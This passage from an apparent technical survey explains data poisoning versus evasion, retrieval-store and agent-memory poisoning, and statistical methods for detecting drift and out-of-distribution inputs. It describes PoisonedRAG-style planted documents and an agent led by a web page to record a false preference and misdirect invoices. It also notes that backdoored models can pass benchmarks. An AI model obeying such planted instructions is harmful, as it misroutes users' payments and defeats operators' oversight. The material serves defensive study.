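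A single message can both evade a filter at deployment and poison its training data. Suppose the filter from the running example counts every message it delivers as honest mail unless a user reports it. It has learned from 10,000 honest messages, of which 1% contain "prize" and 10% contain "meeting". A spammer sends 500 messages that each contain "prize", "meeting" and "agenda". They all get through, as before, and nobody reports them.

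The share of honest mail that contains "prize" is now $600/10{,}500 = 5.7\%$, and the share with "meeting" is $1{,}500/10{,}500 = 14.3\%$. Next, the spammer sends a message with only "prize" and "meeting". The odds that it is spam used to be $20 \times \tfrac{1}{10} = 2$, so the old filter would have blocked it. They are now

$$\frac{20\%}{5.7\%} \times \frac{1\%}{14.3\%} \approx 0.25,$$

or 4 to 1 in favour of honest mail.

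Under the counterfactual test, the 500 messages were evasion when they arrived, because a filter trained on clean data let them through. The later message is poisoning, since it passes only because of what the filter learned from those 500. An investigator therefore has to apply the test to a particular input and a particular version of the model, because the question of evasion or poisoning has no useful answer for the campaign as a whole.

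A recent experiment produced both kinds of failure in one system. *WAPP* (2026) describes a firewall that learns from a website's traffic what people normally enter in each form field, and blocks everything else. The researchers slipped malicious requests into the training traffic. For a username field, the learned rules degraded when 0.2% of the traffic was poisoned (about two requests alongside 990 legitimate ones) and broke down at 0.5% (about five). For a free-text field, the firewall let attacks through even without poisoning, presumably because honest entries vary so much that almost anything looks normal.

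Screening the training traffic can protect the username field, but it can't fix the free-text field, whose training data contained no poison. In a separate test, filtering out suspicious observations before learning raised the paper's measure of resistance to poisoning from 53% to 90%. These were test applications with simulated attackers, so the thresholds may differ on a busy website.

Physical machines have the same weakness. Operators of industrial plants often retrain attack detectors on recent sensor readings, because normal readings drift as the plant ages. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor while the detector is learning can make a later attack look normal. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) considers robots that periodically update their model of how the world responds to their actions. The attacker alters some of the recorded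 outcomes but does not interfere with the robot while it works. The robot plans badly only after the next update, when its sensor readings may be accurate.

### Retrieval stores and agent memory

Many assistants look up documents in a database before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who plants documents in the database can change the answers without changing the model's parameters. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question. Vassilev and colleagues mention another attack that needs only one document.

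Researchers call this attack poisoning, and in some ways it resembles poisoning of training data. The attacker acts once, the documents stay in place, and every user who asks the question gets the bad answer. Yet Vassilev and colleagues list it under indirect prompt injection, a deployment-time attack.

The counterfactual test supports their classification if "input" means everything the model reads, because the model was trained on clean data and still fails whenever it receives the user's question together with the planted documents. If "input" means only the user's question, the test seems to give no sensible answer. Retraining on clean data would change nothing, yet an assistant with a clean database would answer the same question correctly. In that case, it makes more sense to ask whether the question would have failed with a clean database.

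The same goes for an agent that keeps notes between tasks. Suppose it reads a web page that tells it to send all invoices to a new address, and it records this as the user's preference. The next day the page no longer matters, but the note still misdirects invoices. A developer won't find the cause in the training data or in that day's emails. Deleting the note fixes the problem and is much easier than retraining, but somebody has to know that the note exists and which page it came from.

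Calling these cases poisoning is reasonable as long as one specifies what has been poisoned. The location of the corrupted material matters more to an operator than the label, because the operator has to search differently for corruption in the parameters, in a store that the model consults, or in the current input.

### Clean data and robust behaviour are separate achievements

Securing the training data does not prevent the failures described in the two previous sections. A developer could check the origin of every training document and still deploy a model that fails at a new hospital or obeys an instruction in an email.

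Good behaviour in use also doesn't show that the training data is clean. At the largest size, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored 58.5% on average on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Tests against adversarial inputs might not have exposed the poisoned models either, because they cover a chosen set $S$ of changes, and a trigger can lie outside it.

Adversarial training can reinforce poisoning because it teaches the model to give each example's recorded label under every permitted change to the input. If an attacker has chosen a wrong label, the model learns to give it under those changes too.

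A company that buys a model usually can't inspect its training data, and no test can rule out every trigger. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating such models as untrusted components and designing applications to limit the damage from attacker-controlled outputs. For example, an agent without permission to run downloaded programs can't run an attacker's program, whether the command comes from a backdoor or from a web page the agent reads.

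## Detecting drift in incoming data

A lender that approves a loan today may wait a year to find out whether the borrower repays. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe how banks cope with this delay. They regularly compare their current customers with those they had when they built the model, because a large difference is a reason to doubt the model's predictions before any loan has gone bad. Most drift monitors similarly track inputs or model outputs and don't need correct answers, so they can't detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

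### The basic monitor

A basic monitor measures how much a window of recent live data differs from reference data, which is a sample of normal data. It raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold.

In the spam example, 10.5% of messages originally contained "prize". Once raffle mail makes up a tenth of all messages, the share is about 19.5%. If the monitor computes the share from the latest 200 messages, chance will typically shift the result by about 2 percentage points, so a rise of 9 points stands out. With a window of 20 messages, the typical error is almost 7 points, and the same rise could easily be due to chance. A longer window can reveal smaller changes, but it takes longer to fill, and for some time after a change, most of the messages in it will be from before the change.

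Many monitors set the threshold with a two-sample test. The test computes a p-value, the probability that two samples from the same distribution would differ by at least the observed amount. The monitor raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen significance level, such as 1%.

### Three two-sample tests

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one number at a time, such as the length of a message. For every value $z$, it takes the share of each sample that is at or below $z$, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

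$$D = \sup_z \,|F_{\text{ref}}(z) - F_{\text{live}}(z)|.$$

If 40% of the reference messages have at most 100 words but 52% of the live ones do, then $D$ is at least 0.12. With 1,000 messages in each sample, chance produces a gap above 0.06 only about 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.12 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it can detect changes in spread as well as in the average.

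Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose "prize" and "free" used to appear in the same messages and now appear in different ones. If each word is as common as before, no test on a single word will detect the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. It relies on a similarity function $\kappa$, called a kernel, which is close to 1 for inputs that are nearly identical and close to 0 for inputs that are far apart. The squared discrepancy is

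$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{\kappa}(\text{ref},\text{ref}) + \overline{\kappa}(\text{live},\text{live}) - 2\,\overline{\kappa}(\text{ref},\text{live}),$$

where $\overline{\kappa}$ is the average similarity over pairs of different inputs. If both samples come from one source, inputs are about as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the operator pools the samples, splits the pool at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as large as the real one. The drawback is cost, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. The test also tends to lose power when inputs have very many features.

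The remaining approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The operator labels reference inputs 0 and live inputs 1, trains on half of them, and measures accuracy on the other half. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. Suppose the held-out half contains 500 old and 500 new inputs, and the classifier labels 540 of them correctly. Guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time. Reading the messages that the classifier most confidently labeled new is a good way to find out what changed. Before training, the operator has to remove obvious giveaways, such as the date in an email header, because they would let the classifier succeed every time even if nothing else had changed.

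### What *Failing Loudly* found

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran the best-known early comparison of these methods in *Failing Loudly*. They took two standard sets of small images, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and altered some or all of the test images, for example with random noise, rotation or adversarial changes. In some tests they also removed a tenth, half or all of the examples of one class. They gave each method between 10 and 10,000 of the test images and recorded how often it detected the shift at the 5% significance level.

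An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, so the researchers also tried compressing each image into a short list of numbers before testing. One method used the probabilities that an ordinary image classifier assigned to the ten classes. When they ran a separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each number, they applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

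| Share of shifts detected, by number of test images | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the classifier's probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on the output of an untrained compressing network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

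Testing the classifier's probabilities worked best on average. This surprised the researchers, because the theory behind the method covers only label shift. The method is also convenient, because anyone who runs a classifier already has its probabilities. Another surprise was that many separate tests did about as well as MMD, despite the heavy correction. But detection rates varied widely with the type of shift. With 1,000 images, the best method found strong rotations and similar distortions 97% of the time and the thinned-out class 40% of the time. It found faint noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

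A high detection rate is not enough to recommend a monitor. *Failing Loudly* counted every detection as a success, but one of its tests raised an alarm about the original split of the handwritten digits into training and test sets, which was supposed to be random. The 6s in the training set lean slightly to the right, a real difference that did not harm the classifier. A later survey of 94 studies, *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), reports that practitioners find two-sample tests too sensitive, and that people who get too many alarms stop paying attention to them.

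The case for testing a classifier's probabilities has also become weaker. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that a classifier trained on a single kind of data discards whatever doesn't help it tell the classes apart. For example, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help diagnose a disease, so a model trained only on X-rays would discard that information. A monitor that checks only the model's outputs could then miss a different kind of image. The paper is about judging single inputs, so it doesn't overturn a result about batches, but it is a good reason to also monitor some raw features or the features of a more broadly trained model.

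### The population stability index

Banks mostly use a different measure, the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts customers into $B$ categories and compares each category's current share $p_j$ with its share $q_j$ in the reference data:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}.$$

Suppose 50% of a lender's applicants were low risk, 30% medium and 20% high when it built its model, and the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%. The middle category adds nothing, so

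$$\text{PSI} = (-0.15)\ln\frac{0.35}{0.50} + 0.15\,\ln\frac{0.35}{0.20} \approx 0.0535 + 0.0839 \approx 0.14.$$

By custom, an index below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the bank has to rebuild the model. So this lender should investigate. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis, who also named the index. Lewis presented them in an example and did not derive them from a tolerable amount of change or from sampling error. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also notes that people use them without reference to their rates of false alarms and missed changes.

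The index tends to be higher in small samples, even when the population hasn't changed. With no change, it averages roughly $(B-1)/n$ for a sample of $n$ customers in $B$ categories. For 50 customers in ten categories that is 0.18, which is high enough to call for investigation. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 24% of such samples went above 0.25 without any change in the population. With 200 customers or more, practically none did. In the lender's case, if the new shares came from 40 applicants, an index of 0.14 or more would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If they came from 400, chance could be ruled out.

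Potgieter and colleagues also complain that the upper cut-off misses real changes in large samples. When the population had shifted by a true index of 0.1, the cut-off of 0.25 would have triggered a rebuild in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. This complaint is less convincing, because a large sample measures the index accurately, and an accurate 0.1 should stay below 0.25. The result is a failure only if the bank thinks a shift of 0.1 justifies a rebuild. Still, the rule is hard to defend when the same shift usually triggers a rebuild in a small portfolio and almost never in a large one.

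### Why very large samples flag trivial changes

Replacing the fixed cut-offs with a significance test causes the opposite problem. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank that built a model when 50% of its customers were male. In a later sample of 100,000 customers, 50.5% are male. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so at any usual significance level the bank would reject the claim that nothing has changed. The stability index for the same change is 0.0001, a thousandth of the lower cut-off.

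When the test rejects the hypothesis of no change, the population probably has changed a little, because real populations are never exactly constant. The smallest gap the test can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With a million examples in each sample, a gap of 0.002 is enough to reject at the 5% level, so a monitor on a busy service will raise an alarm almost every time it runs.

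One remedy is to use a measure of change that doesn't depend on the sample size. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size that divides the change in each category's share by that category's standard deviation and takes a weighted average. They suggest that a change matters in practice when it reaches 0.1. The change in the share of men has an effect size of 0.01. The lender's shift from 50/30/20 to 35/30/35 has an effect size of 0.225, well above the cut-off, although it falls in the middle band of the stability index. The new cut-off is also a rule of thumb, based on the paper's numerical examples.

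Potgieter and colleagues instead keep the significance test but change the hypothesis. The bank first decides how far any category's share may move, say 5 percentage points, and the test raises an alarm only if the data would be unlikely under any change within that tolerance. This seems the better approach, because it accounts for sampling error and requires the bank to state how much change it will accept. The test can't determine the tolerance, though, because that depends on how much damage a given change would do.

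### False alarms from repeated testing

Suppose a monitor tests 200 features every day at the 1% level. If nothing changes, each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so the monitor raises an average of $200 \times 0.01 = 2$ false alarms a day, or about 730 a year. This average holds even if the features are correlated. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%.

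With the Bonferroni correction, the monitor would test each feature at $0.01/200 = 0.005\%$. The chance of any false alarm would then be at most 1% a day, which still allows three or four a year. But the monitor would be less sensitive, needing about two and a half times as many examples to have an even chance of detecting the same change in a feature's average.

Correcting for repeated tests over time is harder than correcting for tests across many features, because nobody knows in advance how many days the monitor will run. Testing each day separately also ignores the evidence from earlier days. If a feature is slightly too high every day for a month, each test may fall short of the threshold even though the month's data as a whole are strong evidence of drift.

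### Monitoring a stream

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations. Let $z_t$ be today's reading minus its normal average, divided by its normal standard deviation. The monitor starts from $S_0 = 0$ and updates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k),$$

raising an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the sum fall on ordinary days, and the maximum stops it from going below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that would delay a later alarm. With $k = 0.5$, readings of 0.2, 1.5, 1.2, 0.3 and 2.0 give sums of 0, 1.0, 1.7, 1.5 and 3.0. This version detects only rises, so operators usually run a second one for falls.

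CUSUM guarantees an average time between false alarms. With $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$, and independent, normally distributed readings, false alarms occur about once every 930 days. If the average reading then rises by one standard deviation, the alarm comes after about 10 days. Testing each day's reading separately, with equally rare false alarms, would take about 52 days. For a known change of this kind, no method with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. But an operator who ran a separate CUSUM on each of 200 features would get a false alarm every four or five days.

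CUSUM needs to know what is normal. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, learns it from the stream. It keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1, such as whether each message contains "prize", and considers ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac1m = \frac1{n_0} + \frac1{n_1},$$

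it discards the older part. Here $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the sizes of the parts, $n$ is their sum, and $\delta$ is a limit that the operator chooses. The window therefore grows while the data are stable, which makes the monitor more sensitive, and shrinks after a change.

If the values are independent and their average hasn't changed, the chance that ADWIN wrongly cuts the window at any one check is at most $\delta$. Because this bound applies to each check separately, a $\delta$ of 1% allows up to ten false alarms on average over 1,000 checks. There are usually far fewer in practice because the formula is conservative, but this also makes ADWIN slow to detect real changes. After 10,000 ordinary messages, it would need roughly 1,100 more to detect that the share containing "prize" had risen from 10.5% to 19.5%.

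Conformal martingales give a stronger guarantee, a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The monitor gives each new message a strangeness score, for example its distance from the most similar earlier message, and calculates what share of the messages so far are at least as strange. If the order of the messages carries no information and ties are broken at random, these shares are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

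The monitor then bets against this. It starts with a capital of 1 and, after each message with share $p$, multiplies the capital by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A very strange message with $p = 0.01$ multiplies it by 5, and the most ordinary message halves it. As long as nothing changes, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. The capital in a fair game has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, so a monitor that raises an alarm at 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. Starting from a capital of 1, three messages in a row with $p = 0.01$ would trigger the alarm, since $5^3 = 125$.

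However, the capital from this bet usually shrinks while the data are stable. After 50 ordinary messages it has typically fallen below a ten-thousandth of its starting value, and the monitor has to regain all of that before it can detect a later change. An operator can restart the bet periodically, but each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm, so the lifetime guarantee no longer holds. Strange messages also join the set that later messages are compared with, so a new kind of message gradually stops looking strange.

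All of these guarantees hold only if the readings are independent, or at least if their order doesn't matter. Real streams often violate this condition. Office mail, for example, is different on Saturdays, so a monitor that treats the whole week as one distribution may raise an alarm every weekend. Rabanser and colleagues left monitoring over time as an open problem because neighbouring observations tend to be correlated. An operator can compare Saturdays only with other Saturdays, but must first know about the weekly pattern.

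### Scoring a single input

Drift tests compare batches of inputs, whereas out-of-distribution detection scores each input separately, which lets a system withhold an answer or pass the case to a person. It can flag the first unusual input, while a batch test needs enough unusual inputs to change an average.

Confidence-based scores use the model's own probabilities. The simplest is the largest probability that the classifier gives to any class,

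$$s(x) = \max_k \, p(y = k \mid x).$$

If a classifier of cats and dogs assigns an image a 98% probability of being a cat, the image's score is 0.98. If it assigns 55% to "cat" and 45% to "dog", the score is 0.55, and the detector may flag the image.

Distance-based scores use the model's features, the numbers it computes from an input just before it chooses a class. Let $e(x)$ be the features of input $x$, $\mu_c$ the average features of training examples in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

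$$d(x) = \min_c\; (e(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu_c).$$

Dividing by the covariance gives a deviation more weight where the training data vary little. If two features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 0.5 in one of them adds 0.25 to the distance when that feature's standard deviation is 1, and 25 when it is 0.1.

Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure how many inputs from outside the training distribution it also accepts. A detector that guessed at random would accept 95% of those too. This convention is useful for comparing detectors, but it can produce too many false alarms in a busy service. Suppose one input in 1,000 comes from outside the distribution and the detector catches 60% of these. Out of a million inputs, it correctly flags 600 and wrongly flags 49,950, so only about 1% of its alarms are correct. Ma, Zou and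 Liu, in *A Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat this as another case of repeated testing and propose a rule for choosing thresholds that limits the expected share of alarms that are false.

How well detectors work depends heavily on what counts as outside. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, collected 655 photographs that ImageNet's makers had put in one of its 1,000 classes but that belong to none of them, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray. They tried 21 detectors on eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, and the best combination still accepted 64.4% of these photographs. With one of the strongest classifiers, the best detector accepted them at 3.8 times the rate it accepted images from an earlier benchmark. These photographs are exceptionally hard cases, because people had already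 mistaken every one of them for a member of a known class. Detectors also did poorly in *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials. Five detectors, including distance-based ones, were about as bad as guessing, accepting 93% to 95% of outside materials on average.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such failures are to be expected because neither confidence scores nor distance scores measure whether an input comes from a different distribution, which is what an operator wants to know. A confidence score measures the model's uncertainty about which of its known classes to choose, and a distance score measures whether the input has unusual features. A model trained only on familiar classes is also not trained to distinguish those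 classes from everything else.

A classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks learned features that hardly distinguished dogs from cats. When it was shown dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected them as unfamiliar with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Model confidence is also an unreliable way to detect unfamiliar inputs. A photograph that contains two known objects makes a model unsure even though both are familiar, and an unfamiliar object can get a confident answer. Across 14 ImageNet models, the usual confidence scores failed to flag more than 60% of out-of-distribution images on average.

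To see how much of the error a better score could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both familiar and outside images, an advantage no real detector has. This "oracle" still made mistakes on hard cases, even with the largest model they tested. The result shows that a small adjustment to the scoring formula is unlikely to be enough. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong as a general statement because the oracle was linear and saw only one layer of features.

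Much of the remaining gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the useful features were different for each set of outside images, so nobody can choose them without knowing which images will arrive. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) describes a similar problem in published results, where part of a reported improvement disappears on a different set of outside images.

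Li and colleagues also reject the usual fixes. Training a model to be unsure about some outside images helped it detect most other kinds of outside images, but reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when its training examples resembled the outside inputs that came later. Averaging over several plausible models measures uncertainty about the model's parameters, and that uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist.

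Whether an input is foreign depends on what foreign inputs look like as well as on $P$, so a detector that flags inputs unlikely under $P$ can flag familiar ones by mistake. Li and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The detector would flag a value of −3 because it is rare among familiar data. But −3 is far rarer among foreign data, so it is almost certainly familiar.

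This is the strongest part of the argument, and it applies to every detector trained only on familiar data. It also suggests that the question can't be answered without some assumption about the alternatives. In practice, a detector would need a stated target, such as photographs from the wrong type of scanner, and a test on examples of that target.

Some apparent detector failures are caused by faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents with an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance. The supposedly unfamiliar class, office memos, had been in the training data, so the detector was correct to treat it as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the score rose to 0.911. In 19 corrected tests, however, a classifier that had seen labelled outside examples almost always recognized them, and no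 detector without such examples did as well. Balachandran regards the criticisms of the benchmarks and of the detectors as complementary.

A different reply is that operators rarely care where an input came from. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong. Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would then reject the input the model handles correctly and accept the one it gets wrong. If the aim is to catch wrong answers, low confidence on an ambiguous photograph is a good reason to ask a person, even if the photograph is familiar. This is a fair defence of using confidence scores to warn of likely errors, although they still miss confident errors, such as a dog that the model confidently calls a cat.

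A score that is nearly useless for single inputs can still detect drift in a batch. With an AUROC of 0.537, the score barely helps to tell whether a particular photograph shows a dog. But if every new photograph showed a dog, comparing 1,000 of their scores with 1,000 scores from familiar photographs would give a difference of almost three standard errors, enough to raise an alarm at the 1% level. One dog photograph among 10,000 familiar ones would not visibly change the result of the same test.

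## Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

An alarm from a drift test means that the inputs have changed, but an operator needs to know whether the model now makes more mistakes. Drift is harmful if it raises the model's risk by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$ that the operator has chosen:

$$R_Q(f) > R_P(f) + \epsilon.$$

With enough labeled live data, one can tell whether drift is harmful by counting the model's errors. But labels often arrive late or cost too much, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate $R_Q(f)$, the model's expected error on live data, from few or no labels.

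### The limit on monitoring without labels

Suppose a spam filter delivers a newsletter to 1,000 subscribers, half of whom have lost interest and would now call it junk. The messages are the same as they would be if everyone still wanted them, so a monitor that sees only the messages and the filter's outputs is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. If it has a 1% chance of a false alarm when everyone wants the newsletter, it has only a 1% chance of detecting that the filter is now wrong about half of the deliveries. A larger sample of messages doesn't help it tell the two cases apart.

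Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled live inputs is as hard in general as finding the best possible model. Suppose an operator knows the training distribution and the distribution of live inputs perfectly, but assumes nothing about the classifier. They can work out its live accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible relation between live inputs and correct answers. Someone who knew that relation could also work out the best answer to every live input. Every label-free method therefore has to assume something about the shift.

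Even knowing that the shift is one of two familiar types isn't enough to tell whether it is harmful. The earlier medical test, for example, detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. In its original population, 10% of people were ill, so two thirds of the people it flagged were ill. At a new clinic, the share of people flagged rises from 13.5% to 22%.

If this is label shift, illness has become more common but the test detects it as well as before. Then 20% of patients are ill, and the error rate is 6%. If it is covariate shift, and the test result is the only input, each result implies the same probability of illness as before. Then a third of the flags and about 1.2% of the negative results are wrong, and the error rate is 8.2%. The clinic's unlabelled data are the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell curves, in which the two assumptions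 imply different error rates for every classifier.

Knowing what causes what can help an operator choose between assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) associates label shift with predicting causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms, and covariate shift with predicting effects from causes. For example, pneumonia causes coughing, so a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia during a pneumonia epidemic. By contrast, a smoker's risk of lung cancer needn't change when more people smoke, because smoking is a cause of the disease.

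### Correcting for a change in prevalence

Under label shift, an operator can calculate the new class frequencies from the model's outputs. If a fraction $\pi$ of the new clinic's patients are ill, the test flags 90% of them and 5% of the rest, so

$$0.22 = 0.90\,\pi + 0.05\,(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{0.22-0.05}{0.90-0.05} = 0.20.$$

Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of classes. The confusion matrix $C$ records how often, on labelled data from $P$, the model outputs class $i$ when the correct answer is $j$. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of live inputs for which the model outputs class $i$, and let $w_j = Q(Y=j)/P(Y=j)$ be the factor by which class $j$ has become more common. Then

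$$\mu = C\,w, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = C^{-1}\mu.$$

For the clinic, $w$ is 2 for ill patients and about 0.89 for healthy ones. In the original population, 1% of people were ill but not flagged, and 4.5% were healthy but flagged. Weighting these gives a new error rate of $2 \times 1\% + 0.89 \times 4.5\% \approx 6\%$. A developer can also use the weights to retrain the model for the new mix of patients.

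The corrected estimate of prevalence can be far from the share of patients a model flags. Lipton and colleagues imagine a model trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia, which flags 5% of chest X-rays the following January. If the model detects half of all cases and wrongly flags 0.05% of patients without pneumonia, it would have flagged about 0.1% of patients in training, close to the true prevalence. With the same error rates, the January figure implies that nearly 10% of patients now have pneumonia.

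This works even if the model is inaccurate and its stated probabilities are unreliable, but the training data must include every class that occurs in use, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. For two classes, the detection rate has to differ from the false-alarm rate. If the two rates are close, sampling error makes the estimate very imprecise. With 1,000 patients, the prevalence estimate from the test above has a typical error of 1.5 percentage points. A test that flagged 30% of ill people and 25% of healthy ones would give a typical error of about 28 points.

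*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes a variant of the basic estimator that builds the confusion matrix from the model's probabilities instead of its final choices. It also describes a family of methods based on maximum likelihood. Epidemiologists used a forerunner of the basic estimator as early as 1966, but Lipton and colleagues learned of this only after submitting their paper.

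All of these methods fail if the distribution of inputs within a class changes. Suppose that 10% of the clinic's patients are ill, as in the original population, but a harmless virus makes more healthy people test positive. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 14.4%, the test again flags 22% of patients. The correction would still give a prevalence of 20% and an error rate of 6%, although the true figures are 10% and 14%.

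### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier's confidence is another source of evidence. If answers given with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level, average confidence would equal accuracy. Developers can adjust a model so that this holds on familiar data, but it seldom holds on new kinds of data.

Garg and colleagues instead use confidence to set a threshold:

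1. Measure the model's error rate on held-out labelled data from $P$. Suppose that it gets 100 of 1,000 examples wrong.
2. Choose the confidence level that exactly 100 of those examples fall below, whether or not they are the ones it got wrong. Suppose this is 0.72.
3. Count the live inputs with confidence below 0.72. If there are 180 in 1,000, the estimated error rate is 18%.

The estimate is correct as long as the number of right answers below the threshold equals the number of wrong answers above it, so the threshold doesn't have to separate right answers from wrong ones. The second step makes these numbers equal on $P$, and the method assumes that they stay equal on $Q$.

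The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. For comparison, it includes average confidence and a method that trains two models on the same data and uses their disagreement rate as the estimated error rate. Garg and colleagues first used familiar data to adjust every model's confidence.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | Confidence threshold |
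|---|---|---|---|
| New versions of ImageNet | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images (WILDS) | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews (WILDS) | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar varieties | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new varieties | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new varieties | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

The threshold method gave the best estimate in every row. But in the last two rows, the classes contained varieties that were absent from training, as when a classifier that learned "dog" from some breeds is shown others. Estimates in those cases could easily be off by 11 or 18 points, so an operator can't use them to enforce a tolerance of 5 points.

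Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple classifier that relies on one sound feature and one shortcut. If the shortcut becomes less reliable and nothing else changes, the threshold method estimates the loss of accuracy correctly. But if the values of the sound feature become less extreme, the method overestimates accuracy. This error is dangerous in a monitor because it would make a harmful change look milder than it is.

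### Disagreement between models

Models that agree on old data can disagree on new data, as the date rule and the wording rule did for spam. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a monitor based on such disagreement.

D3M avoids training many separate models by giving a neural network a final layer that produces a distribution of possible scores for each input. The operator can then draw many alternative sets of predictions from one network. Before deployment, the operator does this for batches of held-out data and, for each batch, records the highest rate at which any set differs from the network's main predictions. In use, the operator calculates the same number for a batch of live inputs and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the recorded values. This check needs neither live labels nor the original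 training data, which hospitals may not be allowed to keep on the monitoring system.

The method assumes that the rule linking inputs to correct answers hasn't changed. If it has changed, for example because subscribers have lost interest in a newsletter, the alternative predictions may agree with the main ones as much as before, and all of them may be wrong.

Even if the rule hasn't changed, disagreement doesn't prove harm, because the deployed model may be the one that is right. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which disagreement would imply a higher error rate, but no shift can meet it. The disagreement between two models would have to rise by at least twice an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, including disagreement, so disagreement can't rise by more than the limit.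 An alarm from D3M is therefore a good reason to collect labels, but it doesn't show that the model has got worse.

The test can also miss harmful drift. If the alternative models disagree with the deployed model as much on old inputs as on new ones, the theory predicts that the test will detect harmful drift about as rarely as it raises false alarms, however much live data the operator collects. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because fewer alternatives fit the training data as well as it does.

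In experiments, D3M often needed very few inputs to detect a harmful shift. Nguyen and colleagues used shifts known to reduce accuracy and set the false-alarm rate at 10%. On tumour images from a new hospital, D3M detected the shift in 89% of batches of ten images, compared with 16% for a test of the classifier's outputs based on the work of Lipton and colleagues. With batches of 50, the rates were 99% and 87%. On a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set, D3M detected the shift in 74% of batches of 50, and the output test detected it in 12%.

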